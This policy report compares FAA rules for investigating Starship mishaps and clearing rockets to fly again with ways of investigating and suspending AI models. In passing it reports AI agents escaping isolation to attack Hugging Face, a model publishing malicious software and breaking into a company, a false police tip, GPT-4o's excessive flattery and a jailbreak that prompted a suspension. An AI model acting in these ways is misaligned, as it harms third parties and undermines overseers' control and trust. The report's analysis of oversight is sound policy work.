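The 2022 agreement classifies launch failures mainly by the harm they caused. Its debris rule also covers what might have happened, but only when debris has damaged something. The rule would not have applied to the jet that declared an emergency and crossed a Starship debris zone, because no debris hit it.

A rule like this would leave developers in charge of nearly every AI incident described so far, including the Hugging Face break-in, since none of them injured anyone. An alternative would be to ask whether the same failure could plausibly have caused deaths or comparable damage, and whether a working safeguard or only luck had prevented it. No source proposes this exact test, but applying both to some real and hypothetical cases shows the difference:

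| Incident | Who leads under a 2022-style rule | Who leads under a near-miss test |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face** | Developer | Outside body, because the agents got past their isolation and attacked for days |
| **Mythos 5 publishes malicious software** | Developer | Outside body, because the 15 machines that installed it could have belonged to anyone |
| **An internal research model breaks into a company, then stops** | Developer | Unclear at first |
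| **A model sends police a false tip** | Developer | Developer, unless the tip put someone in danger |
| **A user follows a model's advice and poisons someone (hypothetical)** | Outside body | Outside body |

The research model's case shows why near misses are hard to sort. Its decision to stop looked reassuring until Anthropic's re-runs showed how rarely it stopped. A death is plainly serious, but the seriousness of a near miss may depend on experiments the developer has not yet done. Even an entirely honest developer could therefore mistakenly keep an investigation that should have gone to an outside body.

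Aviation relies only partly on a threshold. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident and can also take up incidents that raise significant safety issues. The 2022 agreement likewise preserves the authority of both the NTSB and the FAA, whichever leads. An AI law could automatically send deaths and serious injuries to an outside board and let the board take over any other case when new evidence appeared. To know when to step in, the board would need to get the developer's reports and data from the beginning, as the NTSB does when the FAA leads.

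A near-miss rule could also overload a small board. Developers run millions of tests, and almost any unauthorised action by a capable model could have ended badly in other circumstances. The board would need the power to leave most cases with the developer, and it should publish its reasons so outsiders could check whether it was consistent.

### Evaluators by agreement

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

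Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people from METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed.

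Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower and differ from one assessor to the next. It had already published principles for outside assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

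- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for attempts by models to undermine their own or their successors' controls.
- **Goodfire** will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make training safer.
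- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

METR works with both companies. Its work at Anthropic covers the company's risks and practices in general, while its work at OpenAI covers one training run and, under a preliminary agreement, a second test of the monitoring system.

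Some of OpenAI's restrictions on Apollo would affect what an incident investigator could report. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

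*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but cannot publish its results on such models. An unreleased model did most of the attacking at Hugging Face, so in a similar case the same restriction would keep the most important findings from the public. Transluce's full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will disclose any refusals and accepts no payment for the pilot.

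| | NTSB investigation | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Anything relevant to the accident | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Subjects agreed with each assessor |
| **Access** | Parties may not withhold relevant information | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and staff |
| **Publication** | The board publishes its report and the factual record | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |
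| **Redaction** | The law protects trade secrets, but the board can release business information when safety requires it | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| **Ending it** | The company cannot end the investigation | Anthropic could withdraw its voluntary access | Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months |

Several AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of its promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

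Anthropic's arrangement also has critics. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many ties to the industry, and because any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

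Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. The terms address part of the criticism by giving METR a right to publish, but they do not remove the social ties or give METR any power to stop a test, order a repair or stay against the company's wishes. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank has no power to remove those examiners.

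### The case for leaving developers in charge

Developers have a strong claim to expertise. Anthropic's most informative evidence came from rerunning its models under altered conditions, which required access to the models, a lot of computing power and knowledge of how it had trained them. A new board would have trouble hiring people who could do this work, because developers compete for the same researchers.

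The party system is a partial answer. The developer's engineers could run the experiments while the board chose them and interpreted the results. The 2022 agreement works this way for physical tests, which the lead investigator chooses and witnesses.

But facts and analysis are harder to separate in AI than in a rocket accident. When a metal strut snaps in a test, everyone can read the force on the gauge. The result of re-running an AI incident depends on where researchers cut the transcript, what they change and how they classify the model's response. The board would need its own specialists to make those choices, even if the developer ran the computers.

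Developers can also work faster. Anthropic published its full assessment 48 days after it began searching its transcripts. The NTSB took nine months to reach a public hearing on SpaceShipTwo, close to the ten months that the agencies now allow for a factual report alone. An AI developer may replace the model involved within that time. By its September assessment, Anthropic was already comparing Mythos 5 with a newer version.

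An outside investigation doesn't have to delay every repair. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations, and its party system is partly meant to give companies the information they need to start fixing a fault early. An AI developer could close an open internet connection on the first day, while an outside board spent months finding out why nobody had checked it.

The last argument is that each additional investigator with access to a model's weights creates another opportunity for theft. But investigators can work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, so they do not need to take the weights away. Launch investigators already handle information that export laws restrict because it could help a foreign military.

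Reports and evidence are harder to protect than the weights. A precise account of how a model escaped its sandbox could help other developers close the same gap, but it could also show an attacker how to exploit it. A board that collected such evidence from every developer would be an attractive target for foreign spies, so it would have good reason to leave most of the material with the developers.

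## How a rocket is cleared to fly again

After a mishap, a launch company can wait for the FAA to accept its final report or ask to fly sooner under a return to flight determination. SpaceX has done both with Starship. In January 2025, it lost an upper stage near Caribbean air routes. The FAA cleared the next flight 41 days later, and SpaceX lost that flight's upper stage too, at a similar point in its ascent. Whether the FAA was wrong to clear the flight depends on what the clearance was meant to guarantee.

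### The two routes

On either route, the FAA must determine that no system, process or procedure related to the mishap affects public safety or any other aspect of the company's licence.

If the company takes the first route, it completes a final report that identifies the root cause and the corrective actions. If the FAA accepts the report after reviewing it, the agency closes the investigation. The company must then carry out the corrective actions and meet all its other licence requirements before it launches.

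A return to flight determination starts with a request from the company. The company must show that it has identified measures to prevent a recurrence and will have them in place before the next flight. It must also show the FAA either that the mishap did not jeopardise public safety and further flights would not pose an unacceptable risk, or, if the mishap did create a risk, that it has reduced that risk enough. According to the news organisation ProPublica, this practice began during the first Trump administration under the name "expedited return-to-flight".

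A company that is still investigating can reasonably be required to take preventive measures, because engineers can have a probable cause and a repair well before they finish the report. SpaceX published its explanation of the January 2025 failure in February, about a month before the FAA accepted the final version. However, later work might overturn the early explanation, as happened with Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins.

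The FAA lists six factors that it considers, among others, when deciding on a request:

- what happened in the mishap and what resulted, including how far the rocket strayed from its normal flight path and whether it produced unplanned debris;
- how well the company's safety organisation performed;
- how well the safety-critical systems performed, especially the flight safety system, which can destroy a rocket that goes off course;
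- whether the flight safety analysis, which estimates the danger to people from a flight, is still valid;
- whether the functional hazard analysis, which identifies failures that could endanger the public, is still valid;
- whether the mishap could have harmed the environment.

These factors do not include the rocket's chance of completing its next mission. A company can do well on most of them after an explosion if the rocket stayed within its planned corridor, the destruct system worked and the debris fell where the analysis had predicted. A rocket whose destruct system failed would be harder to clear, even if it had delivered its satellite.

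### A closed investigation is not a launch licence

The first Starship flight, on 20 April 2023, shows how much can remain to be done after the FAA accepts a report. The launch pad's foundation broke up during lift-off and threw debris and sand into the air. The rocket then left its expected path, and its automatic flight safety system issued a destruct command. Starship broke up only after "an unexpected delay", according to the FAA's letter to SpaceX closing the investigation (FAA, 2023). The agency classed the flight as a mishap because a safety-critical system malfunctioned, launch property suffered unplanned damage, and the vehicle was lost.

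SpaceX's final report was dated 21 August. The FAA accepted it on 7 September and announced the next day, 141 days after the flight, that the investigation was closed. The 63 corrective actions included redesigning hardware to prevent leaks and fires, strengthening the pad, adding design reviews, and doing more analysis and testing of safety-critical systems.

SpaceX still could not launch. Its licence had authorised a single flight, so it needed a modification to fly again, and to get one it had to give the FAA evidence that it had implemented the corrective actions. The FAA would consider this requirement met once SpaceX had completed the actions "directly tied to public safety", so the company did not necessarily have to finish all 63 first. Closing the investigation also did not settle the environmental reviews of the launch site, and the FAA (2023) warned in its public announcement that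 the closure did not signal an immediate return to flight. The second Starship flew on 18 November, 71 days after the investigation closed.

The FAA checks corrective actions at several points. It reviews the company's evidence when it considers a licence modification. Its inspectors can then watch the preparations for launch, including the installation and testing of flight safety components, readiness reviews and rehearsals. Once the FAA approves a modification, the company must operate as its application described. If it doesn't, the FAA can fine the company, or suspend or revoke its licence.

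These checks show whether a company has made a change more reliably than they show whether the change will work. An inspector can confirm that a new vent is on the rocket, but engineers may not know until the next flight whether it is large enough. The FAA also distinguishes between actions that affect public safety and those that don't, which leaves the company to decide when to make many of the improvements that would help a mission succeed.

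SpaceX needed a separate licence decision after Flight 1 partly because its licence covered only one flight. A company whose licence covers many launches may need a modification only if its corrective actions involve changes that are material to public safety. Closing the investigation can then be very close to giving permission to fly. When the FAA closed its investigation of Flight 12 on Monday 13 July 2026, SpaceX was preparing to launch as early as that Thursday.

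### How much risk the rules allow

The FAA can clear a rocket with a poor record because it can compare the next flight's risk to the public with numerical limits. The current limits, in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, cover the risk of casualties, meaning deaths or serious injuries.

| Who or what is at risk | What the company calculates | Limit for each launch |
|---|---|---|
| **The public as a whole** | Expected number of casualties | 0.0001, or one per 10,000 launches on average |
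| **Any one member of the public** | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 1 million |
| **Neighbouring operations personnel as a whole** | Expected number of casualties | 0.0002 |
| **Any one of those personnel** | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Aircraft** | Probability of being hit by debris that could cause a casualty | 1 in 1 million |
| **Critical assets, such as property vital to national security** | Probability of losing their function | 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 for a critical payload |

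Neighbouring operations personnel are people who must work at or beside the launch site but are not part of the launch. The figure for the public as a whole excludes them and people in aircraft, and both groups have their own limits. The same numbers apply separately to a reentry.

Analysts calculate the expected number of casualties by multiplying the probability of each possible failure by the average number of casualties it would cause, then adding the results. Suppose a rocket has one possible failure, with a 50 per cent chance of happening, and the debris would cause an average of 0.00015 casualties. The expected number is 0.000075, which is within the limit. If the failure were certain, the expected number would be 0.00015 and the company could not launch. But if the company moved the flight path so that the debris would cause an average of only 0.00005 casualties, it could meet this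 limit even if the failure were certain.

A company can therefore reduce the risk by making its rocket more reliable or by keeping people away from the debris. For a new rocket, keeping people away is usually quicker. Companies protect aircraft similarly, using hazard areas that keep planes away from possible debris.

The rules also address "high consequence events", such as an accident with multiple casualties, because the average risk can be low even when a rare disaster is possible. A company can protect against these events with flight abort, which usually means destroying a rocket before it can threaten a populated area. Alternatively, it can satisfy the FAA that the vehicle has demonstrated enough reliability, or show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties. Analysts calculate that figure as if the failure had already happened, so a company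 can't meet the limit by arguing that the failure is unlikely.

The results of these calculations must be consistent with previous mishaps and tests, or more cautious. After every flight, even a successful one, the company must compare the flight data with the assumptions behind its safety analysis. It must resolve any inconsistency, such as debris spreading further than predicted, before the vehicle flies again.

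The calculations behind these precise limits are less exact than they may look. For a new rocket, the probability of failure and the behaviour of the debris are both partly judgements. John Crassidis, an aerospace engineer at the University at Buffalo, told ProPublica that estimates of where debris will fall after an explosion like Starship's are "at best" an educated guess.

### The November 2026 proposals

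On 9 November 2026 the FAA proposed three changes to Part 450, with public comments due by 9 December. They follow an executive order of August 2025 that told the transportation secretary to re-evaluate the launch rules, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). All three concern high consequence events:

- **Uncontrolled reentries.** Some vehicles fall out of orbit naturally, with nobody controlling where they come down. The operator could show that such a vehicle would break up enough to make a multiple-casualty event unlikely, instead of calculating the expected casualties from each failure. The FAA estimates that this would save an applicant about 60 hours of engineering work.
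- **Flight abort by phase.** A company can now stop using flight abort for this purpose only if the conditions for doing so hold for the rest of the flight. Under the proposal, it could switch the capability off for one phase and back on for a later one.
- **One casualty figure.** Flight abort rules must keep expected casualties from certain failures at or below 0.01. Some applicants have calculated separate figures for flights that are aborted and flights that stray too far, while others have counted only one of these outcomes. They would all have to calculate a single average that covers both.

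The FAA says the reentry option would be as safe as the current rule, because the debris spreads over very large and mostly empty areas. The averaging proposal would require some applicants to include an outcome they had left out. But for applicants who calculated two figures, a mild outcome could now offset a dangerous one.

None of the proposals would change the limits in the table or the two routes back to flight. Larger changes may come later. SpARC450, a committee set up to recommend improvements to the licensing rules, has called for a review of the risk criteria.

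### Starship's mishaps

The table lists the Starship flights after which the FAA is known to have required a mishap investigation, along with the causes that SpaceX or the FAA gave.

| Flight | Cause | Corrective actions | Investigation closed | Next flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1**, 20 April 2023 | Multiple root causes; propellant leaks and fires, and failure of the pad foundation | 63 | 8 September 2023, after 141 days | 18 November 2023 |
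| **2**, 18 November 2023 | Probably a blocked oxygen filter in the booster; a fire in the upper stage after it vented oxygen | 17 | 26 February 2024, after 100 days | 14 March 2024 |
| **3**, 14 March 2024 | Another probable filter blockage in the booster; clogged valves that cost the upper stage control of its roll | Better filtration and more roll thrusters, among others | Still open at the next flight | 6 June 2024 |
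| **7**, 16 January 2025 | Stronger vibration than expected, which led to leaks and fire in the upper stage | 11 | Late March 2025, after the next flight | 6 March 2025 |
| **8**, 6 March 2025 | Hardware failure in an upper-stage engine, which let propellants mix and ignite | 8 | June 2025, after the next flight | 27 May 2025 |
| **9**, 27 May 2025 | Failure of a part in the upper stage's fuel-tank pressurisation system | Redesign of the part, among others | 15 August 2025, after 80 days | 26 August 2025 |
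| **12**, 22 May 2026 | Heat damage to the booster during separation, and wrong engine alarm settings | 4 | 13 July 2026, after 52 days | 24 July 2026 |

For Flights 3, 7 and 8, SpaceX flew again under a determination. For the other four, it flew again after the FAA accepted its report. The shortest wait was 49 days, after Flight 7, and the longest was 212 days, after Flight 1, whose destruct system had responded late. These waits are weak evidence of how much time a determination saves, because SpaceX also had to rebuild the pad after Flight 1 and prepare a new rocket each time.

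The four investigations that closed before the next flight took less and less time, from 141 days down to 52. SpaceX and the FAA may have become better at the process, but the failures also differed in scale. Flight 1's investigation covered a wrecked pad, a lost rocket and a faulty safety system, while Flight 12's covered a booster that came down too fast in the Gulf.

Flight 12 also shows that an investigation may not cover everything that went wrong. When the upper stage fired its engines to separate, it pushed the booster into an unexpected position and damaged it with heat. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026) reported that five of the booster's engines later failed to reignite and that it hit the water at high speed. One engine on the upper stage also did not work. The FAA reported four corrective actions for the booster's failed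 return. SpaceX said it had modified the upper stage to address "the interconnected causes" of the engine problem, but did not say what those causes were.

Flight 13 was a success, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Nails Test Objectives For Starship-Super Heavy Flight 13* (2026). The next two flights had failures, but the FAA does not appear to have announced a mishap ruling on either.

On Flight 14, in September 2026, one of the upper stage's six engines shut down early. SpaceX first announced that it would not try to reach orbit, then decided that the remaining engines were healthy enough to do so. It cut the flight from the planned six orbits to fewer than two (Foust, 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*). The upper stage came down in the North Pacific instead of off Chile, in one of two landing zones that SpaceX had arranged beforehand and cleared of ships and aircraft (David,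 2026, *SpaceX Report*).

On Flight 15, in November, a guidance problem made the booster abandon its return to the launch tower. Malik (2026) reported in *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch* that it diverted offshore and triggered its own destruct system just above the water. SpaceX had planned for both diversions, and the FAA may have approved exceptions in advance, as it did for the booster on Flight 9. That would explain why there appears to be no ruling on either flight, even though losing a booster or ending a mission early would ordinarily suggest a mishap.

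### Flight 7 over the Caribbean

The seventh Starship lifted off from Texas at 5.37 pm Eastern time on 16 January 2025. The US Space Force had helped the FAA draw up "debris response areas", which air traffic controllers would clear if the rocket exploded. These areas stayed open to aircraft during the launch. The rules require a company to notify the public in advance only of areas where debris from a normal flight will fall, so many pilots did not know which areas an explosion could affect.

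The booster returned to the launch tower, but about eight and a half minutes into the flight SpaceX lost contact with the upper stage, which caught fire and broke up. The FAA closed a strip of airspace hundreds of miles long, from around the Bahamas to just east of St Martin, and a second zone south of Key West. At least 11 aircraft were inside the closed airspace. They left within 15 minutes, according to flight data that ProPublica examined.

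The FAA kept the airspace closed for about 86 minutes. Some aircraft circled while they waited, and several began to run low on fuel. One of these, an Iberia flight from Madrid, declared an emergency. A controller warned its pilot that he would cross the zone at his own risk, and the plane landed safely in Puerto Rico.

Debris fell across an area nearly the size of New Jersey. Some of it landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands and damaged a car, but nobody was hurt. A SpaceX executive, Shana Diez, later told a conference that all the debris took "hours" to come down. If so, some was still falling after the FAA had reopened the airspace. Diez, SpaceX and the FAA did not answer ProPublica's questions about the remark.

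Whether SpaceX raised the alarm quickly enough is also disputed. The Wall Street Journal, citing FAA documents, reported in December 2025 that SpaceX had not immediately alerted the agency through the designated hotline and that some controllers first learned of the debris from pilots. SpaceX called the report misleading and denied that any aircraft had been at risk. Controllers have only minutes to move aircraft before debris reaches them, so the 24-hour deadline for reporting a mishap does not ensure that they are warned in time.

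The Air Line Pilots Association, a union with more than 80,000 members, urged the FAA to suspend Starship tests until SpaceX had found and corrected the root cause. The FAA promised to consider how to give flight crews more information before launches. On 26 February, while the investigation was still open, it cleared Flight 8, saying that SpaceX had met "all safety, environmental and other licensing requirements". Kelvin Coleman, who ran the FAA's commercial space office at the time, told ProPublica that the agency had first confirmed that safety-critical systems, such as the one that destroys a stray rocket, had worked properly on Flight 7.

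### Was the FAA wrong to clear Flight 8?

Flight 8 launched on 6 March, and its booster also returned safely. A little over eight minutes into the flight, several of the upper stage's engines cut out and the stage began to spin. SpaceX lost contact about 90 seconds later. Debris again fell towards the Caribbean.

The explanations for the two failures differ, although the resemblance suggests that SpaceX had not fixed the original fault. On Flight 7, vibration several times stronger than in testing stressed the propulsion system and caused leaks. Propellant collected in a space above the engines and burned. On Flight 8, hardware inside one of the engines failed, and propellants mixed and ignited where they should not have. SpaceX described the failures as distinctly different and said that the changes it made after Flight 7 to address vibration and fire risk had worked as designed until the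 engine failed. The FAA later accepted both reports.

On that account, the corrective actions from Flight 7 did not fail. The FAA accepted the final report about three weeks after Flight 8 took off, but waiting for it probably would not have saved Flight 8. The report's 11 corrective actions addressed a different fault, so SpaceX would probably have flown the same engine a few weeks later.

A less favourable reading is that a weakness in how SpaceX tested its new upper-stage design could have contributed to both failures, even though different hardware failed. Both involved escaped propellant and fire near the engines, and the design had first flown on Flight 7. Outside reviewers have found organisational causes of this kind when companies did not. The full reports are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX or the FAA looked for one.

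The clearance should also be judged on how well it protected the public, since that was its purpose. For Flight 8, the FAA extended the zones where debris might fall and told pilots about them an hour and 40 minutes before lift-off. It closed the zones less than two minutes after the explosion. At least five aircraft were inside, fewer than half as many as in January, and they left within minutes. The agency reported no injuries or serious property damage.

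Those precautions were better than January's, but they still relied on pilots getting out of the way after the rocket had exploded. The pilot of one Frontier Airlines flight told passengers the plane had to turn around because it was too close to the debris. The FAA reopened the airspace after about 30 minutes, when the Space Force told it that all the debris had come down. The Space Force later acknowledged that it had relied on computer models rather than tracking the debris in real time. The FAA confirmed that debris fell in the Bahamas but would not give ProPublica the location, so outsiders could not check whether it had landed inside the predicted zone.

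The FAA maintains that "the aircraft were not at risk" after Flight 8. It told ProPublica that limiting the number of exposed aircraft makes a catastrophe "extremely improbable". Coleman said his office had found that the risk from the mishaps was within regulatory limits. SpaceX did not respond to ProPublica's requests for comment. It says publicly that it learns from failures and that they help make Starship more reliable.

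The FAA may be right about the limits. A one-in-a-million limit allows explosions near air routes if the chance of hitting an aircraft is tiny. But the margin for error is small. Aaron Boley, who studies the danger from falling space objects at the University of British Columbia, says that as little as 300 grams of debris could destroy an airliner. After the loss of Flight 7, the FAA also had good reason to expect that another upper stage of the same design might fail. The strongest criticism of the clearance is therefore that it left busy airspace open beneath such a rocket. The FAA's own preparations for the next flight support this criticism.

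### Flight 9 and what approval certifies

By May 2025, SpaceX had lost two upper stages in succession. Officials in the United Kingdom, which is responsible for several Caribbean territories, asked the FAA and SpaceX to change Starship's flight path or take other precautions. The FAA again allowed SpaceX to fly before the investigation of Flight 8 closed. It said that the company had "satisfactorily addressed" the causes of the failure and that the FAA would verify the corrective actions.

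This time, the FAA closed the airspace before the launch. The closure extended 1,600 nautical miles from the launch site, across the Gulf and through part of the Caribbean, and the agency estimated that it could affect 175 or more flights. The FAA required SpaceX to launch outside peak travel hours and advised the main airport in the Turks and Caicos to shut during the flight. It attributed the larger closure partly to an updated safety analysis and SpaceX's plan to reuse a booster for the first time. Coleman said that Starship's earlier failures and the concerns of Caribbean countries had also influenced the decision.

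SpaceX lost both stages of its reusable rocket in a test flight on 27 May, the booster over the Gulf and the upper stage over the Indian Ocean. The FAA diverted one aircraft and held another for 24 minutes. It reported that no debris had fallen outside the closed area, though pieces of the booster later washed up on Mexican beaches. The precautions protected air traffic much better than those for Flight 7 had, but most of the burden fell on the airlines and passengers whose flights had to change.

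In approving the flight, the FAA therefore certified that the risk to the public was acceptable, not that Starship worked. The agency could reduce the risk from a third failure by moving aircraft out of the way, without waiting for SpaceX to build a reliable upper stage. Anthropic similarly cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, which limited the harm its models could do during tests without first correcting their behaviour.

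An approval also applies to a particular kind of flight. Starship's upper stages had come down in the ocean until Flight 15, when SpaceX caught one at its launch tower in Texas on 14 November 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). That return meant reentering over land. Two months earlier, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said his main concern was a breakup that would "rain debris on people". The FAA could accept a breakup over the Indian Ocean but might not accept one on that route, even if the rocket were no more likely to fail.

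## Suspending an AI model and restoring it

Grounding a rocket between flights doesn't interrupt anyone's use of it. But millions of people may be using an AI model when its developer discovers an incident, and agents built on it may be halfway through long jobs, so stopping it does some harm immediately. However, a developer can suspend some of a model's functions and leave the rest running, which a launch company cannot do with a rocket.

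### What a developer can stop

| What stops | What can continue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **A whole model** | The developer's other models | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| **One version** | The version before it | OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| **A tool or permission** | Any work that doesn't need it | Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations |
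| **A group of users** | Service to everyone else | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 |
| **Internal use** | Service to customers, if the model is on sale | The fictional developer in *The Frontier Scenario* stops its own staff using a model |
| **Further training** | Use of finished models | OpenAI paused parts of its training after the Hugging Face break-in |

How much to suspend depends on the cause. If an agent did damage because it had a permission it didn't need, removing the permission may be enough. If the fault lies in how the developer trained the model, every product built on that model may share it, and so may other models trained the same way, as with Mythos 5's biased reasoning. But the developer has to choose on the first day, before it knows the cause. The cautious course is to suspend more than seems necessary, then narrow the suspension as evidence comes in.

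An abrupt stop can also cause an accident. An agent that loses its connection while moving a company's files may leave them split between the old and new locations. The developer needs a procedure that lets the agent finish or undo its current step and tells the customer where it stopped. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle or suspend them as well as shut them down. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures that such proposals take for granted. AI developers could rehearse shutdowns, as launch companies rehearse their mishap plans.

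### Released weights

All of these options depend on the model running on computers its developer controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it without the developer's help. The developer can't switch these copies off, see what people do with them or make anyone install a correction. Users can also train the safeguards out of a copy and share the result.

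Meta lost control of a model this way in 2023. It had offered the weights of LLaMA, its language model, only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take down the copies, but people kept sharing them.

A regulator could still order the developer to stop distributing the weights, ask hosting sites to remove them, and forbid cloud companies to offer the model. Most businesses would probably comply and move to a corrected version, so these measures could reduce accidents, but they would do little about a criminal who already has a copy. EU law allows the European Commission to order a model's recall, but the developer could not retrieve copies from thousands of private computers.

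For a model with published weights, the regulator's main decision comes before release. After an incident, the regulator could still apply something like the launch process to the developer's next model, and withhold permission to publish its weights until the developer had explained what went wrong with the previous model.

### Four suspensions and how they ended

None of these suspensions relied on a law written for AI.

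| | Legal basis | Trigger | Conditions for return | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States** | Export controls | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards | None made public | 12 June to 1 July 2026 |
| **ChatGPT, Italy** | EU data protection law | A data leak, and objections to how OpenAI handled personal data and children's access | Privacy notices, ways to object and an age check | 31 March to 28 April 2023 |
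| **Grok, in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines** | National communications and internet rules | Sexualised images of real people | New safeguards, or commitments to add them | Between about one and three weeks, in early 2026 |
| **GPT-4o update, worldwide** | None, as OpenAI acted voluntarily | Excessive flattery of users | None, as OpenAI went back to an older version | Withdrawn from 28 April 2025, three days after its release |

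The American order is the only one of the four that did not follow an incident or a fault already affecting users. The government sent it to Anthropic at 5.21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it saw no other way to ensure compliance.

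The letter did not explain the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It received only verbal evidence, which described asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Sexton (2026) adds in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that another company had discovered the technique and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

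Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government has not published its side. But even a serious jailbreak would raise the question of whether a failed safeguard counts as an incident. Under the launch rules, SpaceX agrees with the FAA beforehand on failures that won't count. Anthropic had warned when it released Fable 5 that people would find narrow ways around its safeguards, and had added monitoring to catch them, but it had no regulator to make such an agreement with.

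Access returned after 19 days. According to Sexton, the administration did not explain why it had lifted the restrictions or what had changed to make the model safe. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the suspension prevented any harm or whether Anthropic had to correct anything to end it.

Italy's data protection authority was much more open about its conditions. On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some payment details. Ten days later the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. In April the authority published a list of requirements, each with a deadline. OpenAI met the most urgent ones and restored the service on 28 April. It had until the end of September to introduce a full age-verification system, and the authority did not finish its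 investigation until December 2024.

That sequence resembles a return to flight determination, since the service resumed with some measures in place and the inquiry still open. But the conditions had little to do with the leak. OpenAI had fixed the bug before the order, and the authority used the suspension to address wider objections, such as whether OpenAI had any legal basis for training on personal data. A company in that position can't shorten its suspension by finding the cause of the incident.

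A regulator that can't disable a faulty feature may have to block the whole service, as happened with Grok, a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok's image tools to undress or sexualise real people, including children, in photographs. Malaysia's communications regulator sent the companies two notices and objected that their replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines followed. The governments could only tell internet providers to block all of Grok, while xAI could restrict the image tools themselves and did so that month.

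Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February on the basis of a letter from X describing the steps it was taking, on condition that X carried them out. The FAA would normally require stronger evidence than a written promise before allowing a flight.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update was the quickest and least disruptive of the four. The update made ChatGPT so eager to please that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version three days later. The restoration took about a day. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good before the release. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

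Users had a working product throughout because the older version was still available. Going back to it also avoided the question of when the suspended version was safe to return. But reverting works only if the older version doesn't have the same fault, so it wouldn't have helped much with the 2026 break-ins, which involved several generations of Claude.

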